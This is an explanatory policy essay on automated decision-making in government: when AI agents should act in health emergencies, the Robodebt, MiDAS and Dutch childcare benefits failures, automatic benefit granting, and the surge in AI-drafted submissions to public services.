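*Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, 2026) explains why major decisions in US health emergencies often pass from experts to elected officials. Some measures require legal powers that only those officials have. A governor, for example, can declare an emergency, redirect money and suspend laws that hinder the response. Elected officials are also politically accountable for the result.

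Restrictions also involve choices that no forecast can settle. Closing schools may slow the spread of an infection, but it hurts parents who can't work from home more than those who can. An agent could estimate both effects, but somebody has to decide how much lost income or schooling is acceptable to prevent one infection. People who disagree with that decision need someone they can question and vote out. They may be less willing to follow a rule if nobody will defend it in public.

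The case against leaving everything to officials is that they can be slow. Yang and colleagues argue that governments often miss the short period in which they could contain an outbreak, because of bureaucracy and a lack of political will. Campbell adds that leaders without health training are prone to common biases in a crisis. An agent with authority to act would avoid some of these delays, which could save lives.

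But most of the delay comes from waiting for officials to take up the decision, not from the approval itself. If cases double every four days, they grow by about 0.7% in an hour and 19% in a day. An official who decides within an hour therefore adds little to the outbreak, while one who takes a week to call a meeting lets cases more than triple. A department can shorten the wait by having an official on call, agreeing response plans in advance and passing the decision to a deputy if nobody answers. The agent can prepare the evidence and a draft warning before the official responds.

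Yang and colleagues take a similar position, though not quite consistently. They describe agents "issuing graded alerts" when the risk passes a threshold, but in their worked example a person verifies each draft first. They also say that law and safety require human approval before anyone acts on a recommendation.

Speed is a better argument for automatic action when the danger arrives faster than a person can respond. Earthquake warning systems alert people's phones automatically because the shaking may be only seconds away. They rely on sensors and fixed rules, and taking cover for a false alarm does people little harm. Few decisions in an outbreak are like this. The nearest equivalent may be an automatic request for clinics to test patients with certain symptoms. Officials could approve its wording and trigger in advance, and the department could send a correction the next morning if it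 proved to be a false alarm.

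## What happens when machines decide on benefits and public services?

Benefits agencies have let software act on claims for decades, so they have a longer record of automated action than screening programmes or outbreak teams. The best-known failures, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, involved software much simpler than an AI agent. In each case people had chosen a harsh or unlawful rule, which would have hurt claimants even if officials had applied it by hand.

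### Australia's Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government looked for past overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with tax records. Those records gave only a total for each job, and the government spread that total evenly over the period of the job. If the result was higher than the reported income, the person might owe a debt.

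Suppose a student works full time for the first half of the tax year, earns A$26,000, and then claims a study payment while earning nothing. If her employer reports the job as lasting all year, averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, although she reported her income correctly. An expert who advised the later public inquiry makes the same point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Averaging assumes stable earnings, which students and casual workers often don't have.

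*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), describes which steps ran without staff once the full system started in September 2016. Software sent the letters. If a person didn't reply or left gaps in the online form, the software used averaged income in place of the missing information and calculated a debt. At first, it also added a 10% recovery fee unless the person gave a personal reason for the mistake.

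Under the earlier process, an officer wrote to the employer for payroll records, and could use averages only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The new process dropped the employer checks and left people to find payslips that might be six years old. The department had been investigating about 20,000 discrepancies a year and planned 783,000 for 2016-17, almost 40 times as many.

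A person usually checked the calculation only if the recipient objected, and sometimes the check came too late. Glenn describes Ms C, who had worked casually for several employers while studying. The system calculated a debt of A$4,386. One employer had closed and another had archived its records. She asked for a reassessment in early November 2016, but a debt collector demanded the full amount in December. In January she wrote to the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress. A manual reassessment two weeks later cut the debt to A$508.

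The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million, according to Beach (2026) in the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Beach also reports many documented deaths connected to these debts.

The government's own lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. A tribunal then rejected averaged debts in numerous cases, but the department kept using averaging. It also told a Senate inquiry that wrong notices were not errors, because the system was supposed to work by asking people to respond (The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017)). The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019, the same month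 recipients began a class action.

An agency judging the scheme by its complaint and appeal rates would have seen little sign of the problem. In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter, and about 2% of cases led to an appeal. After the full launch, the department received complaints about fewer than 1% of its letters, partly because staff often did not record objections as complaints.

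Outside scrutiny also fell short. Glenn criticised the letters, the planning and the help on offer, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. That finding covered whether the software followed its rules, not whether the rules were lawful. The investigation also had bad information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people referred to the Commission. One of the two, a former senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, according to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney.

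The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The public inquiry concluded that the scheme instead cost a net A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement that could cost up to A$548.5 million more.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. When a claimant's information conflicted with other records, MiDAS could set an overpayment and a fraud penalty, and send the claimant a questionnaire, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023). Michigan law allowed penalties of up to four times the overpayment.

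Claimants who sued over the system, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, said that questionnaires went to online accounts they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, the software found that they had committed fraud. Fraud requires intent, so MiDAS was in effect inferring intent from an unanswered message. The claimants also described a calculation, much like Australia's, that spread a worker's wages evenly over a quarter.

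Many cases had no human reviewer. Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as a system designed to operate without human oversight. It had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015, and when the state reviewed some of them, 93% of the findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That review covered cases the computer had decided alone. The agency then turned to roughly 28,000 others in which staff had played some part (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)).

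The agency's completed review found errors in 85% of the fraud findings made by computer alone and in 44% of those with some staff involvement, IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but it seems likely that staff prevented many false accusations. They still let many through, which fits the evidence that reviewers often accept a system's wrong advice.

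Appeals, lawsuits and audits exposed the errors. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. This does not establish the 92% error rate that the article gives for the whole system, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The auditor also found that many of the accused had not received proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

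### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013, it gave applications a risk score using a model trained on past cases. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, so there was a human in the loop. But they were not told why a score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data-protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

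If a parent received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own share of the fees, officials read the law as requiring her to repay the whole €10,000. The highest administrative court supported that reading until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents faced such demands or other harsh treatment, and many fell deep into debt.

Much of the worst harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair came from investigations that people ran, although the affair is often blamed on an algorithm. Officials who suspected a childcare agency of fraud sometimes stopped the allowance of every family that used it. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised one such case, which affected more than 200 families. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept pressing for documents, and a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December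 2020. The government resigned the following month.

### Bad rules and bad automation

Better software would have solved only some of these problems.

| Failure | Wrong with the policy | Wrong with the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaging had no legal basis, and recipients had to disprove the debt | Software calculated debts when people did not reply, at a scale that left no time to ask employers |
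| MiDAS | The state treated conflicting records as a sign of fraud, with very large penalties | Software decided that people had acted dishonestly, often without anyone reading the case |
| Dutch affair | Small gaps in the paperwork led to full repayment, and officials treated whole groups as suspects | Scores steered checks towards families without Dutch nationality and gave officials no reasons they could question |

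Robodebt shows the difference most clearly because staff ran it by hand first, applying the same approach to 100,000 discrepancies from July 2015. Everyone who replied in that phase spoke to an officer who could listen and use some judgement. The officers probably prevented some wrong debts, but income averaging was just as unlawful when they did it.

An agent could have avoided some of the errors by asking Ms C's employers for payroll records, reading scanned payslips, or noticing that a student's wages stopped in July. Robodebt's software couldn't do any of this. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the public inquiry described the software as extremely rigid because its rules stayed in place until a person changed them.

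An agent told to average income, as the Robodebt system was, would have done so too, and might have written a fluent letter explaining why the debt was correct. It would have scored well if the department had tested its accuracy against the department's own rules. An agency therefore needs to check that a rule is lawful before testing how well an agent follows it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. An auditor would need full access to the legal advice as well as the software. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry, quotes the commissioner's dismay that existing watchdogs had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

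In both Robodebt and MiDAS, the software treated a failure to reply as evidence against the person. People fail to reply because they have moved, are ill, or can't read or understand the letter, and none of these is evidence of a debt or fraud. The agency knows least about cases with no reply, so they are poor candidates for automatic action against the person.

### When software grants a benefit

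Automation has a better record when it gives people something they are entitled to. Portugal offers poorer households a discount on electricity, but few received it when they had to apply for it. In July 2016 the government began matching tax and social security records with energy companies' customer lists and applying the discount automatically. The number of households receiving it rose from fewer than 200,000 to more than 600,000 within months. Changes to the eligibility rules may account for part of the increase.

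The software could be simple because the government already held most of the evidence. Wrongly giving a household the discount also cost only a few euros a month. The scheme left out some people, such as tenants whose landlord's name was on the electricity contract. Like people missing from a screening list, they may never find out that they were left out.

Automatic approval can also cause harm if the agency handles the remaining cases badly. Medicaid insures people with low incomes, and US states must try to renew their coverage using existing data before asking them for a form. When states resumed regular renewals in 2023, this spared millions of people the paperwork. But about 30 states had set up their systems to check whole households together. If the data could not confirm one parent's eligibility, the system might send the family a form. If the family didn't return it, everyone might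 lose coverage, including children who clearly still qualified. Federal officials found the error that summer, and nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to regain coverage.

The states' software helped people by renewing their benefits automatically, and when it did not renew someone, the state was only supposed to ask for more information. The harm came at that next step, where once again people lost benefits because they did not respond. An agency that plans to automate only approvals therefore has to look at what happens to everyone the software does not approve.

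### What government agents do in 2026

The best-known government agents mostly answer questions, fetch documents and complete requests that a person has made. There is little public evidence that they refuse or end benefits by themselves. Most claims about how well these agents work come from governments or their suppliers, so the claims are weaker evidence than the inquiries into the older systems.

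Ukraine launched Diia.AI, a chat assistant in its government services portal, in September 2025. Its first service was an income certificate, which the agent fills with data it retrieves and delivers to the user's account on request. *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) cites Diia.AI as an agent that already carries out services. But the certificate only reports what a register contains, and the user can see if the income is wrong before giving it to a bank. The ministry claims that Diia.AI was the first national agent of its kind, but this is not evidence of how often it makes errors.

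Parazzoli and Monge describe TAMM, Abu Dhabi's app for a wide range of public services, as still building chat access to processes that involve several agencies. In October 2025, the emirate's government announced a more autonomous feature, which it said would renew licences, pay bills and book medical appointments according to preferences the user had set. The user would not have to start each task. An agent could then renew the parking permit for a car the user had sold, and the user might notice only when the payment went through.

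Little independent evidence shows how much of this TAMM does without confirmation. In *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi* (Al Hammadi), Deloitte consultants say that agents can already gather information from different government systems and complete administrative processes, and they recommend keeping higher-risk decisions under human oversight. The article gives no results, and Deloitte has shown its own agent products built on the Abu Dhabi government's digital platform, so these are a vendor's claims.

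In July 2025, Virginia announced a pilot in which an AI agent scans regulations and guidance documents for requirements that conflict with state law, repeat each other or are needlessly complicated. The agent has high autonomy over what it reads, but officials decide what to change. Its worst mistake might be to label a useful safety requirement as redundant, and an official would have to agree before the requirement was removed.

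PYMNTS, a trade publication, credits Virginia's use of agents with cutting permit times by nearly 80% and finding more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. Most of those savings can't have come from agents, because when the state announced its agent pilot, it was already claiming savings of over $1.2 billion a year from a wider programme to cut regulation, begun in 2022. The article also reports that more than half of US federal agencies plan to pilot agents, while fewer than a third have an oversight framework and fewer than a third have a documented way to switch an agent off.

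### Demand from citizens' own AI

Members of the public also use AI to deal with government. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for services in 12 countries where this might have caused a surge that strained staff. With help from a language model, they considered 2,288 services and found 84 possible cases in 11 countries. Each case needed an official or another credible source to attribute the surge to AI, and officials did so in 58 of the 84.

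In 87% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues studied, AI made it easy to write legally sophisticated text, which a person then submitted. Submissions became more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The study found no evidence of agents working through government websites by themselves, possibly because the websites are hard to use. Parazzoli and Monge cite a World Bank-led comparison of 166 countries in which AI systems were much better at describing public services than at operating them.

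The evidence is consistent with AI raising demand in many places, but it can't show by how much. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures on volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Officials may also find it convenient to blame chatbots for complaints that have other causes. The strain has mostly been moderate so far. Schmitz and colleagues think the greatest risk is to services where a successful claim is worth a lot of money and a difficult process once deterred people, such as courts and tax offices.

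The length of submissions may be a bigger problem than their number. The head of a body for council lawyers, quoted in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), says complaints to English councils used to run to about two pages and are now often around ten times as long. London's transport authority received a record number of information requests in 2025-26, but only 5% more than its previous peak. If an office gets 1,000 two-page complaints a month and staff spend three minutes on each page, the work takes 100 hours. A 28% rise in the number of complaints would increase that to 128 hours, while the same 1,000 complaints at 20 pages each would take 1,000 hours.

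Some of this demand is a good thing. Agencies have long relied on the effort involved to keep numbers down, and people with good cases sometimes give up. An article in Computer Weekly estimates that an AI agent could file an appeal against a council tax band for about 12p. In the Robodebt pilot, 60% of people never contacted the department after the first letter. With a free tool to explain income averaging and draft an appeal, many more might have objected, and the government would have found it harder to ignore them. A surge in appeals may mean that chatbots are producing nonsense or that the agency is making mistakes, and staff have to read at least a sample to find out which.

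Governments can respond quickly by making it harder to apply, as they did in 14 of the 84 cases. Japan blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on the sender's internet address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests. These measures often work, but they discourage people with little money or confidence more than they discourage determined campaigners. A fee for appeals would probably have kept Robodebt's errors hidden for longer.

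### Why the surge pushes agencies towards automation

In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools of their own, usually for a single step such as summarising comments or detecting forged medical certificates. There is a strong case for doing more, because councils get no extra money when complaints rise and usually can't ignore those written by chatbots. Britain's information regulator, for example, treats information requests drafted by AI as valid. An agent could find the actual complaint in a 20-page letter, check whether the laws it cites exist, and group letters about the same missed bin collection. Some British councils already use AI to summarise information and draft replies, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*.

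But the surge also makes automated handling riskier. A summary of a 200-page complaint may leave out the one sentence that says the writer is about to lose her home. People can use AI to forge evidence, as some applicants for disability benefits in Brazil have tried to do with medical certificates. They can also keep rewording a claim until the agency's agent accepts it. An agency that receives a claim from someone's agent can't see what the person asked for or tell whether the person read the claim. Parazzoli and Monge add that if agencies limit how many requests they accept, the people with the most effective agents may get most of the attention.

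Agencies may be most tempted to automate refusals, because refusals clear a backlog quickly, but this could easily backfire once appeals take little effort. If an agency refuses 1,000 claims a month and AI tools raise the share of people who appeal from 2% to 40%, it would have 400 appeals to hear instead of 20. If the agency then lets an AI agent reject the appeals too, the two sides' software could exchange letters for months without an official learning that the original refusal was wrong.

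A slower solution is to change what the agency asks for. A form could ask which decision the person disputes, what is wrong with it and what they want to happen, with limited space for each answer. This would also help the many people whose chatbots leave out the outcome they want. The form would work less well for someone with an unusual problem, so it would need to include a way to reach a person. *When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research institute TNO, likewise concludes that governments need to modernise how they deliver services.

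Automatic granting goes further because it leaves no application for a chatbot to write, as when Portuguese households get a discount automatically. Schmitz and colleagues include this among the possible responses, but warn that large redesigns need investment, cooperation between agencies and often new laws, and can take years. None of the redesigns in their 84 cases was that large.
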